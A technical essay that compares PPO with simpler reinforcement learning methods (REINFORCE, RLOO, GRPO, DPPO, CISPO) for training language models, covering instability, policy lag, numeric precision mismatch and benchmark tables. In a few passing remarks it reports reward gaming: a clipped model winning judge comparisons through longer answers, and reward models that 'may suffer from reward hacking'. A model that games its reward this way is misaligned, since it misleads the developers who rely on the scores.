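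Response length may be a harder limit than model size. The responses in these studies were short, from about 50 tokens for a summary to at most 1,024 for a program. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that standard PPO failed on a 32-billion-parameter model, well inside the tested range of sizes, when the model had to write long chains of reasoning. Its outputs became much shorter, and its performance did not improve. The fix combined a new way of computing advantages with value-model pretraining, which PPO-max already used. Defenders of PPO can reasonably count this as another known failure with a known fix, but someone who uses PPO in a new setting may have to diagnose a new failure themselves.

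## The case that PPO training is fragile at scale

PPO settings that work well keep working only while training conditions stay the same, and critics argue that they rarely do in large runs. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* that a team that fixes the clip range before training has to retune it whenever the task, the model size, or the gap between the sampled text and the current policy changes.

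Nearly all the recent evidence comes from training with GRPO and related methods on maths problems with verifiable rewards. GRPO shares clipping and batch reuse with PPO, so its failures are evidence against those parts of PPO. They are not evidence about the value model, which GRPO lacks, and extending them to learned rewards requires a separate argument.

### Code-level choices before language models

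The claim that much of PPO's gain comes from its code rests on experiments with simulated robots. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, the older method that PPO simplifies. OpenAI's standard PPO code contained nine features that the PPO paper had described only in passing or not at all, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and lowering the learning rate over time. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without features of this kind, and each average reward below comes from at least 80 agents.

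| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra features but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the extra features improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%. With the features in both, PPO and TRPO differed by only 2%. On Humanoid, TRPO with the features outperformed PPO by a wide margin. Removing clipping from PPO did not hurt performance on Humanoid and lowered it slightly on Hopper, but lowered it by 13% on Walker2d.

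Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit that clipping is meant to enforce. Each round starts with the current policy equal to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping doesn't restrain the first update. The size of that update depends on the learning rate and on how steep the objective is. The researchers suspected that this is one reason PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate.

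In a much larger study at Google, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks while varying over 50 implementation choices. When the researchers set all the choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing. Starting the policy's last layer with much smaller weights, a detail that papers rarely mentioned, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling the value model's targets was crucial on two tasks and clearly harmful on a third.

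The same study is also good evidence for PPO. Of the six policy objectives that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried, PPO's performed best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. On the two hardest tasks, it still performed best when every other objective used its own best settings.

Findings from robots about which PPO details can be ignored don't always hold for language models, though. Advantage normalisation made little difference in the Google study, but it rescued the programming runs of Xu and colleagues.

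### Policy lag

Reusing a batch means training on text from a slightly older version of the model, and the lag tends to be longer in large runs because generating text takes up so much of the hardware. In a typical run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 GPUs generated responses and 16 did the training.

Generating a big batch and splitting it into several updates saves time. If the batch has 512 prompts and each update uses 128, the fourth update trains on text that is three updates old. Asynchronous training adds to the lag because the generators keep producing text while the trainer changes the policy. In Khatri and colleagues' preferred scheme, the generators receive new weights in the middle of a response, so a single answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

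As the policy moves away from the one that generated the text, more tokens fall outside the clip range and stop contributing to learning. Widening the range lets those tokens contribute again, but it also allows unsafe updates.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, produced lag by reusing each batch. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on maths problems. Training became unstable at around 8 passes over each batch, and most configurations had collapsed completely at 16. Eight passes is only twice what Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. The remedy was to replace clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the change:

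$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective with the quadratic penalty equals 1.1 at a ratio of 1.2 and 0.875 at a ratio of 1.5. PPO's clipped objective equals 1.2 at both. Once a token's ratio passes 1.2, the clipped objective therefore has no gradient to bring it back, while the quadratic one pushes it back down. Reward rose more slowly at first with the quadratic penalty, but the trained models were about as accurate and the runs stayed stable for longer.

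Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, increased the lag much further by making 1,024 updates from each round of generated text, where standard GRPO makes about four. With the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at a lower accuracy. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly but collapsed partway through training.

The collapse came from responses with negative advantages. Suppose a token had probability 0.2 when the old policy wrote it, and later updates have pushed it down to 0.00001. The current policy would almost never write that token, so it would almost never reach the text after it. But GRPO treats each token separately, so the next token may still have a ratio of 0.9 and be updated at nearly full strength. Training still collapsed when Tian and colleagues removed only the tokens whose probability had plunged, but it was stable when they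 removed the later tokens in the same responses.

The proposed remedy discards a badly scored response if the probability of any of its tokens falls below a tiny fraction of its old value, such as one ten-thousandth. With this rule, 4,096 updates needed four rounds of generation. The method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time on average. Lag is therefore less dangerous than the collapses suggest, but only if the team knows which updates to discard.

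Eliminating lag does not guarantee stability either. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GRPO fresh text for every update, so the current and old policies were identical, every ratio was exactly 1, and clipping had no effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved at first, then collapsed within an 800-step run and ended up far from the reference model. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Using two updates per batch introduced a little lag, which allowed clipping to work, and GRPO stayed stable over 300 steps. Removing clipping made it unstable.

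Zhang and colleagues fixed the collapse by skipping any response whose tokens had an average probability above about 0.86. They reasoned that a given change in probability alters the policy more when the text is near-certain than when it is less certain.

That collapse may have another cause. The ratios were exactly 1 because the training software calculated both probabilities, but different software generated the text, and its probabilities may have differed.

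### Training–inference mismatch

Large runs use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both load the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but their arithmetic and rounding differ. The generator produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel.

Much of the difference depends on the number format. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training language models, uses 8 bits for range and 7 for precision, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.001.

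Small errors in token probabilities can build up over a long response. If the trainer's probability were just 0.1% too low on every token, a response of 5,000 tokens would be about 150 times less likely in the trainer than in the generator. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but the mismatch still grows with length. As a result, the trainer estimates its updates from text that a slightly different policy generated. It also improves a version of the model that nobody will use, because the finished model runs on the generation software.

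Ordinary clipping can't detect this mismatch, because standard GRPO code calculates both the numerator and denominator of the probability ratio in the trainer. The ratio therefore starts at 1 however large the mismatch is.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one open-source training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed in both. The peaks differ by 11 points between two implementations of the same algorithm, which is the kind of gap Engstrom and colleagues would have predicted.

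Correcting each token for the mismatch delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A correction based on the probability of the whole response did prevent it, and training accuracy reached 95%, but learning was slow. Switching both programs from BF16 to FP16 brought training accuracy to 99% without any special correction. At the level of whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

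Switching from BF16 to FP16 also stabilized two other training runs. In BF16, GRPO training of OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps, and a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that trained only small add-on modules collapsed after about 600. The mismatch grew before each collapse, so it is a useful warning sign. In the worst cases, the two programs used identical weights, but one gave a token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

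Mixture-of-experts models are more exposed to rounding differences between generation and training. Some of their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score almost the same, a rounding difference can send the token to one expert during generation and to another during training. The token then passes through different weights, and its probability can change by much more than a rounding error. Many teams use routing replay, which records the experts used in generation and makes the trainer use the same ones. Qi, Liu and colleagues found that FP16 also made training steadier on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, under all three algorithms they tried.

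Saving money on generation can bring the mismatch back. Fakoor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base in BF16 but generated its text in FP8, a cheaper 8-bit format. By iteration 30, GRPO had made the model worse than the untrained one on all five benchmarks. Their remedy measures how uneven the ratios in each batch are:

$$e = \frac{(\text{mean of } \rho)^2}{\text{mean of } \rho^2}.$$

When every ratio is 1, $e$ is 1. If four tokens have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the mean is 1, the mean square is 1.75, and $e$ is 0.57. The method then caps each token's weight in the update at 0.57 and adds a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.43, for moving away from the generating policy. It calculates each ratio from the generator's recorded probability, so it responds to mismatch as well as lag. It has no clip range to tune, and in the FP8 run it kept the model above its starting point.

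### Clipping measures the wrong quantity

Even with fresh text and perfect arithmetic, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor guide to how much a policy has changed. If an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, far outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping blocks further increases. If another update lowers a common token's probability from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, so clipping does not limit it, even though this update moved 150 times as much probability.

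A better measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the changes in probability:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\big|\rho(a) - 1\big|.$$

The second form weights each token's $|\rho - 1|$ by the token's old probability, so the rare token contributes $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$ to the sum and the common one $0.90 \times 0.167 = 0.15$. PPO uses $|\rho - 1|$ only for the token the policy sampled, without this weight. The missing weight matters more for a language model, whose vocabulary is mostly tokens that are very unlikely at any given point, than for a robot with a handful of joints.

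Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this makes PPO both slow and unstable. They use "PPO" for any method with the clipped objective, and their experiments use GRPO. To test the effect on speed, they switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the model learned considerably faster. A likely reason, given in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), is that rare tokens are often how a policy tries something new.

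Their replacement, DPPO, stops an update when the policy as a whole has moved too far. Calculating the full distance over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. The distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, for example, an update can continue after that probability moves from 0.001 to 0.002, but not after it moves from 0.90 to 0.75.

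DPPO trained faster and more steadily than competing methods in five large set-ups, four of them on 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. In one of these, GRPO with a raised upper clip limit collapsed or became badly unstable. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without routing replay outperformed the other methods that used it.

In a smaller experiment, Qi, Zhou and colleagues took an unstable method with no clipping, ran it on the same 1,460-problem test, and looked for the least restriction that would stabilise it. They only had to block updates that made a badly scored token less likely once its probability had already dropped by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5% of updates, yet they caused the collapse. However, a token whose probability drops by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping would have blocked those updates too, provided it used the generator's probabilities.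 The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training needs some limit on each update, but the evidence that PPO's particular limit is inadequate comes from the 30-billion-parameter runs.

Many open-source implementations measure change from probabilities recalculated by the trainer rather than from the generator's original ones. When the researchers switched a stable DPPO run to this method, the mismatch grew and the run collapsed.

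DPPO still requires a limit to be set in advance. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for applying the same limit at every position in a response.

### What changes when runs get longer

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how training behaves over long runs. Their first setup, a method close to GRPO applied to an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe stayed stable until about 6,000. A team that stopped at 3,000 GPU-hours would have judged both methods reliable.

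The usual warning sign was truncation. Responses tended to get longer during training, and more of them hit the length limit. Once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Truncation also reduces the effective batch size, so each update uses less data.

To compare methods before they reached their limits, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems solved after $C$ GPU-hours:

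$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fits show how tuning on short runs can lead to the wrong choice of batch size. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for a batch size of 512 has covered 73% of its eventual gain and the curve for 2,048 only 21%, so a short test would have favored 512. But the larger batch has the higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.605.

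Most settings had more effect on how quickly a run approached its ceiling than on the ceiling itself. The upper clip limit was an exception. In runs with DAPO, a version of GRPO that sets the upper and lower clip limits separately, raising the upper limit increased the ceiling up to a point, but raising it further reduced the ceiling. Zheng and colleagues had seen little effect from the clip range in their much shorter PPO runs. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision also raised the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, although Qi, Liu and colleagues note that this fix was not enough to prevent collapse in other teams' work.

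ScaleRL, the recipe that came out of the study, ran for 100,000 GPU-hours without becoming unstable, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is the best single piece of evidence that reinforcement learning on language models need not be fragile. ScaleRL replaces PPO's clipping with CISPO, which caps the weight of a token with a high ratio but never drops the token from the update. Changing the cap from 4 to 8 made no significant difference. When the researchers put DAPO's clipped objective back into the finished recipe, the recipe reached about the same performance ceiling, but more slowly. The clip range seems to matter most when other parts of the system are poor.

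CISPO's results elsewhere show how much depends on the training setup. Qi, Zhou and colleagues saw it collapse in their small test and again on the 30-billion-parameter model without routing replay. The two teams used different models, software and batch sizes, and nobody has isolated which difference explains their results. This makes it harder to recommend any method as a default, whether PPO or a rival.

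### Engineering problems, and whether RLHF shares them

PPO's defenders can reasonably argue that much of this fragility is not specific to PPO. Policy lag and mismatch affect every method that learns from its own fresh samples, because each needs a generator and a trainer. In the FP16 experiments, better arithmetic almost eliminated the differences between algorithms, and even a basic policy gradient with no clipping did well, so it is hard to blame the algorithm. Of the three mechanisms, only ratio clipping comes from PPO itself, and GRPO inherited it.

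Several of the researchers who proposed FP16 later argued that clipping should be replaced. The two positions are consistent if the clipping rule matters only when some lag or mismatch remains for it to control, as it usually does in practice. Qi, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may exceed FP16's limited range and that developers seeking efficiency may move to FP8. Fakoor and colleagues saw GRPO fail in FP8. Engineers can fix each problem, but they may have to do it again with the next model or generation of hardware. This is routine work for a specialist team, but it is a more serious drawback in a default, which people should be able to use without knowing how their software rounds numbers.

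None of the language-model collapses in these studies involved full PPO. Full PPO uses the same clipping, so it should have the same weaknesses, and its value model would be trained on the same out-of-date text. The robot studies did use full PPO, but they had no separate generation software and no large vocabulary. The "PPO-off-policy" runs in the ScaleRL study have no value model, so they are not full PPO despite the name, which refers to a schedule for generating text.

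There are reasons to expect RLHF training to be more stable. The RLHF studies that support PPO allowed at most 1,024 tokens per response, while the FP16 test allowed 8,000 and ScaleRL's standard runs about 14,000. Shorter responses leave less room for mismatch to build up. RLHF also normally has a KL penalty, which most of the collapsing runs left out. A weak penalty didn't stabilise Zhang and colleagues' run, but a strong enough one stabilised another method they tested without clipping.

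Two of the studies included runs with a learned reward, and the results look different from the collapses on maths. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO, using either clipping or their quadratic penalty. Both produced usable models, even with the KL penalty set to zero, but clipping did more damage to the model's other abilities. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the SFT model scored 59.6, the clipped version 47.0 and the quadratic version 55.6. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, the clipped version won slightly more often than the quadratic version, 18.2% against 17.1%. After correcting for length, it won less often, 7.3% against 11.3%, which suggests that it had learned to score well by giving longer answers.

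Qi, Zhou and colleagues used GRPO and DPPO to train models with 4 and 9 billion parameters against a learned reward model. DPPO's reward rose faster and ended higher. A higher learned reward can come from overoptimisation, so this is weak evidence of a better model, although the smaller model also won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval.

With a learned reward, clipping slowed learning or produced a worse model, and a team watching only for collapse would have missed this. The case that clipping makes RLHF runs crash is much weaker than the case that it makes long reasoning runs crash.

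Some evidence suggests that larger models train more stably. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Truncation stayed below 2% throughout training and below 1% for more than nine-tenths of it, which was steadier than the 8-billion-parameter model. Scout also passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of that model's reinforcement learning compute. The researchers think larger models are better at controlling the length of their answers. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the two worst runs were also at the smallest model size.

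Training that is steadier on average can still fail badly. Khatri and colleagues also tested GSPO, which clips one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token. Its exact clip range mattered little once the order of magnitude was right, but several runs diverged suddenly in the middle of training, and the team could find no bug. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint let them recover on the 8-billion-parameter model, but on Scout the instability came back after every restart.

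## The case for simpler reinforcement learning methods as the default

Some critics of PPO would keep most of RLHF but use a much simpler algorithm to turn reward scores into policy updates. The policy would still write new responses throughout training, and a reward model would still score them. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO guards against problems that rarely arise when training starts from a capable language model.

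The main simplification is removing the value model, which is often about as large as the policy. This leaves three models in memory instead of four, and only one to train. Hwang and Kim (2026) add in *PS-PPO* that training a value model is often a major source of instability. If simpler methods match PPO's results, there is a strong case for making them the default, even though experts can make PPO work.

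### How REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO work

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest of these methods. The policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the response earns a penalised reward $R(x,y)$, and the policy's weights move in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in the weights that makes the response more likely. The advantage multiplies this term, setting the size of the update and whether it makes the response more or less likely. The baseline $b$ is the reward that counts as neither good nor bad. Without it, any response with a positive reward would become more likely, even the worst one in the batch. The policy would still improve on average, because better responses would be reinforced more strongly, but the updates would be very noisy.

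Ahmadian and colleagues use the average of all rewards so far as the baseline for REINFORCE. This adds almost no computation, but it does not adjust for differences between prompts, so a good answer to a hard prompt can score below the baseline.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) fixes this by sampling $k$ responses to the same prompt and comparing each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{(R_1 + \dots + R_k) - R_i}{k-1}.$$

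GRPO compares each response with the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}.$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and that earlier responses to other prompts averaged 2.5.

| Method | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, running average of 2.5 | −1.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +3.50 |
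| RLOO | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | +4.00 |
| GRPO | −0.93 | −0.46 | 0 | +1.39 |

For the response that scored 6, the other three average 2, so RLOO's advantage is 4. The group's mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2.16, so GRPO's advantage is 3 divided by 2.16, or 1.39. (Some code uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 1.87 and an advantage of 1.60.)

RLOO and GRPO calculate advantages in similar ways. Nathan Lambert (2026) shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLOO's advantage is a response's reward minus the group's mean reward, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of responses in the group. With four responses, the multiplier is 4/3. Apart from this constant, the two advantages differ only in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

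That division matters when the scores are close together. If the four scores were 2.90, 2.95, 3.00 and 3.15, RLOO's advantages would be a twentieth of those in the table, but GRPO's would be the same. A learned reward model may easily be wrong by 0.1, so GRPO can train on differences that are mostly error without reducing the advantages to reflect how small those differences are. Kutalev and Markoff had a similar problem when they normalised PPO's advantages late in training.

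With a pass-or-fail reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. If one response in eight passes, its advantage is 2.47, but if four pass, each gets 0.94. Lambert calls this a bias but notes that it may be useful, since a prompt with a single success is often a hard one that the policy is just starting to solve.

Fakoor and colleagues point out that the division also makes GRPO's updates slightly wrong on average, because a response's own score affects both the mean and the standard deviation it is measured against. RLOO avoids this by leaving the response out of its own baseline.

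In their usual forms, GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, while RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward and has no clipping. People mix these parts freely, so two teams that both report using "RLOO" may have run different algorithms.

All three methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If a 500-token answer contains one false sentence, training penalizes the true sentences as much as the false one. Over many samples this should average out, because true sentences also appear in good answers, but it makes learning less efficient as responses get longer. Each update also takes a lot of compute, because the trainer has to process the whole response. Hwang and Kim reduce the compute by training on only the first part of each response and reweighting the updates to correct for the missing part.

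### Why a pretrained start might make PPO's safeguards unnecessary

PPO's designers tested it on policies that began with random weights. Such a policy's early behaviour is mostly noise, and one unlucky batch can do lasting damage. A value model and clipping help control both problems. Earlier researchers had also found that REINFORCE did badly on language tasks, where the policy chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, but Ahmadian and colleagues say those experiments started from random or weak models.

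An SFT model, by contrast, puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of a response, about 60% of the probability went to the most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They therefore expect the model's updates to vary much less from batch to batch.

This measurement supports the argument but doesn't settle it. Even if the most likely token always had a probability of 60%, the chance of writing the most likely 50-token response would be about 1 in 100 billion. The policy can still write a huge number of different responses, and their rewards may vary a lot. Training runs are needed to determine whether the updates are steady enough.

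Ahmadian and colleagues first varied $\lambda$, the setting that controls how much PPO relies on its value model. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a dialogue task, and the reward rose with each increase. At $\lambda = 1$, the value model only supplies a baseline, so its errors no longer bias the update. They conclude that noise in RLHF is too low to justify accepting bias to reduce it.

Another explanation is that the value model was poor. If its predictions were far off, $\lambda = 1$ would do best even if the noise were considerable. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they lead to different advice because a team could try to improve a poor value model. Under either explanation, though, the result favors $\lambda = 1$ for anyone using PPO with an ordinary value model. This doesn't require a new algorithm, and Xu and colleagues already used $\lambda = 1$ in their tuned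 PPO recipe.

The researchers then switched off clipping, and training went about as well or slightly better. When it was on, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average across all their models and datasets.

The figure is low partly because the training runs used only two updates per batch, and clipping can't affect the first. The result shows that clipping is nearly redundant in RLHF runs with short responses and almost fresh data. It is weak evidence about runs that reuse each batch many times or train on text from older versions of the policy.

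### How much of PPO's defeat was tuning

The main comparison used two datasets, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with reference responses from the dataset. "Vanilla policy gradient" in the table is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. It still trains a value model to use as a baseline.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
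|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Ahmadian and colleagues say in their introduction that the most basic policy gradient method beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, but these figures don't quite match their results. REINFORCE with a running average, the version without a value model, beats PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. Vanilla policy gradient does beat PPO by 20.3 points on Llama dialogue, but its smallest margin is 2.8.

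The discrepancy affects which part of PPO is blamed for its weaker results. On Llama dialogue, switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient while keeping the value model gains 20.3 points. Replacing the value model with a running average gains another 3.0, compared with 0.3 and 1.5 on the other two tasks. Most of REINFORCE's lead over PPO therefore comes from how PPO used its value model, not from having one. The small gains from removing the value model still support simpler methods, because a method that needs less compute only has to perform as well as one that needs more.

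RLOO leads by more, but it needs several responses to every prompt, which Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge increases the time spent generating text. So REINFORCE is the fairer test of whether PPO's extra parts are worth having.

PPO's results were also suspiciously bad. On Llama dialogue, its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, about a dozen words, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 was choosing the more helpful reply, and a reply that short will often lose. Zheng and colleagues list response length among the warning signs to watch. On similar dialogue data, Xu and colleagues got nearly all of PPO's gain before any tuning, so a 32% win rate is hard to attribute to PPO in general.

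Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and vanilla policy gradient, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and three for RLOO. Every method ended up at $10^{-6}$, so the extra option does not explain why RLOO won. But the training details describe no search over other settings, such as the value model's starting weights. PPO has more settings that can go wrong, so such a light search favours methods with less to tune.

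A better-tuned PPO might have matched RLOO on summaries. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the best PPO model of the same size won nearly 80% of its comparisons on the same task, close to RLOO's 77.9%. It used a learning rate between the two that Ahmadian and colleagues tried. The comparison is rough, because the judges were different and the PPO figure is for the best model, but it suggests that carefully tuned PPO and quickly tuned RLOO perform about equally well.

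That would still be a good argument for RLOO. Most people choosing a default don't have months to work through a checklist of implementation details, so a method that does well after trying three learning rates is better for them than one that needs an expert to do equally well. But these results don't support the stronger claim that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF.

### Whether simpler methods are steadier

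REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO have fewer parts than PPO, and so fewer ways to fail, which is a reason to expect them to train more steadily. *Back to Basics* doesn't test this directly. It reports results from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which could hide a later decline, and gives one win rate per method with no spread across seeds. It does show that RLOO copes well with noisy rewards and a strong KL penalty, but that test compares RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of several responses, and doesn't include PPO.

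In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) suspect that removing the value model can make training more delicate. A value model reduces the noise in each update, so they expect GRPO, which lacks one, to depend more on the reward scale, the clip range, the KL coefficient and the number of responses per prompt.

One study used GRPO to train three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning tasks, with groups of 4 or 16 responses and two seeds for each setting. Before training on grade-school maths, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 25.6% of a harder set of problems on the first attempt. After training, it solved 40.3% with groups of 4, but only 30.8% with groups of 16. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the larger groups, at 36.5% against 34.8%. GRPO is therefore sensitive to group size, and the best size doesn't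 carry over from one model to another. But the study included no PPO runs, so it doesn't show that a value model would help.

GRPO can also fail very quickly. In the run where Fakoor and colleagues generated text in low-precision FP8, GRPO's reward peaked at 0.542 on step 16. From step 22 it was lower than at the start of training. From step 27 it was below 0.1, and the model was nearly useless. The collapse came while the learning rate was still warming up. A team that saved a checkpoint every 50 steps would have missed the best model.

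In another of their experiments, the text generator sampled more randomly than the trainer assumed, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reward fell from 0.567 to 0.199 in two steps. Changing only GRPO's clip range on the same model, with no deliberate mismatch, also had a large effect. The average reward over the last five steps was 0.196 with a clip range of 0.2, 0.467 with 0.4, and 0.514 with 0.6.

These were single runs without a KL penalty. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did not collapse in the low-precision test, and changing the clip range barely affected it. Full PPO would probably be just as vulnerable, so the collapses are weak evidence that PPO is steadier, but they do show that dropping the value model is not enough to make training safe.

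The failures on maths may not carry over to preference training. The most relevant evidence comes from Çağatan and colleagues, who report no collapse in an RLHF run that used RLOO on Llama 3. The reward rose quickly and then levelled off, and the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by another model, rose from 6.5 to 21.8.

In the same run, the average score over six general benchmarks fell from 0.603 to 0.531, and to 0.505 with the KL penalty switched off. Performance on knowledge questions was unaffected, and grade-school maths improved from 0.762 to 0.813. But the score on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two answer choices per question, fell from 0.719 to 0.536, only slightly better than guessing. The responses also kept getting longer.

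Their version of RLOO keeps PPO's clipping, unlike the one in *Back to Basics*, and replacing the clipping with a gentler penalty prevented more than half of the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether plain RLOO would have avoided the loss, because the team didn't run it, or PPO with a value model. The team also used default settings with only two responses per prompt, so some of the damage may come from settings that an experienced team would have changed. The same complaint applies to the PPO baseline in *Back to Basics*.

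For ordinary RLHF, the simpler methods need less compute and are easier to get right, and they seem to produce models at least as good as PPO's. Nobody has yet tested their repeatability the way Huang and colleagues tested PPO's.

### What developers use

Much of GRPO's popularity, which people often cite as evidence that the field has moved on from PPO, comes from reasoning training, where the reward is a check on the answer. The terminology makes this easy to miss. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, call GRPO an RLHF technique but also say that it inherently needs objective, verifiable rewards. GRPO actually works with any score, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues ran it with a learned reward model. But success on maths problems shows only that GRPO can optimise a reliable reward.

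DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used simple rules to check accuracy and format, and avoided a neural reward model because such models "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. GRPO's best-known success therefore did not involve a neural reward model, which is the hardest part of RLHF.

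The table separates preference training from training on tasks with checkable answers. The entries for DeepSeek-V4 come from DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and most of the others come from Lambert.

| Model | Preference training | Training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) | PPO with a learned reward model | None |
| Ai2's Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million preference pairs | Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts, with a value model |
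| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO, in a final stage that mixes learned and verifiable rewards | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | GRPO, with a reward model that reasons in words | GRPO |

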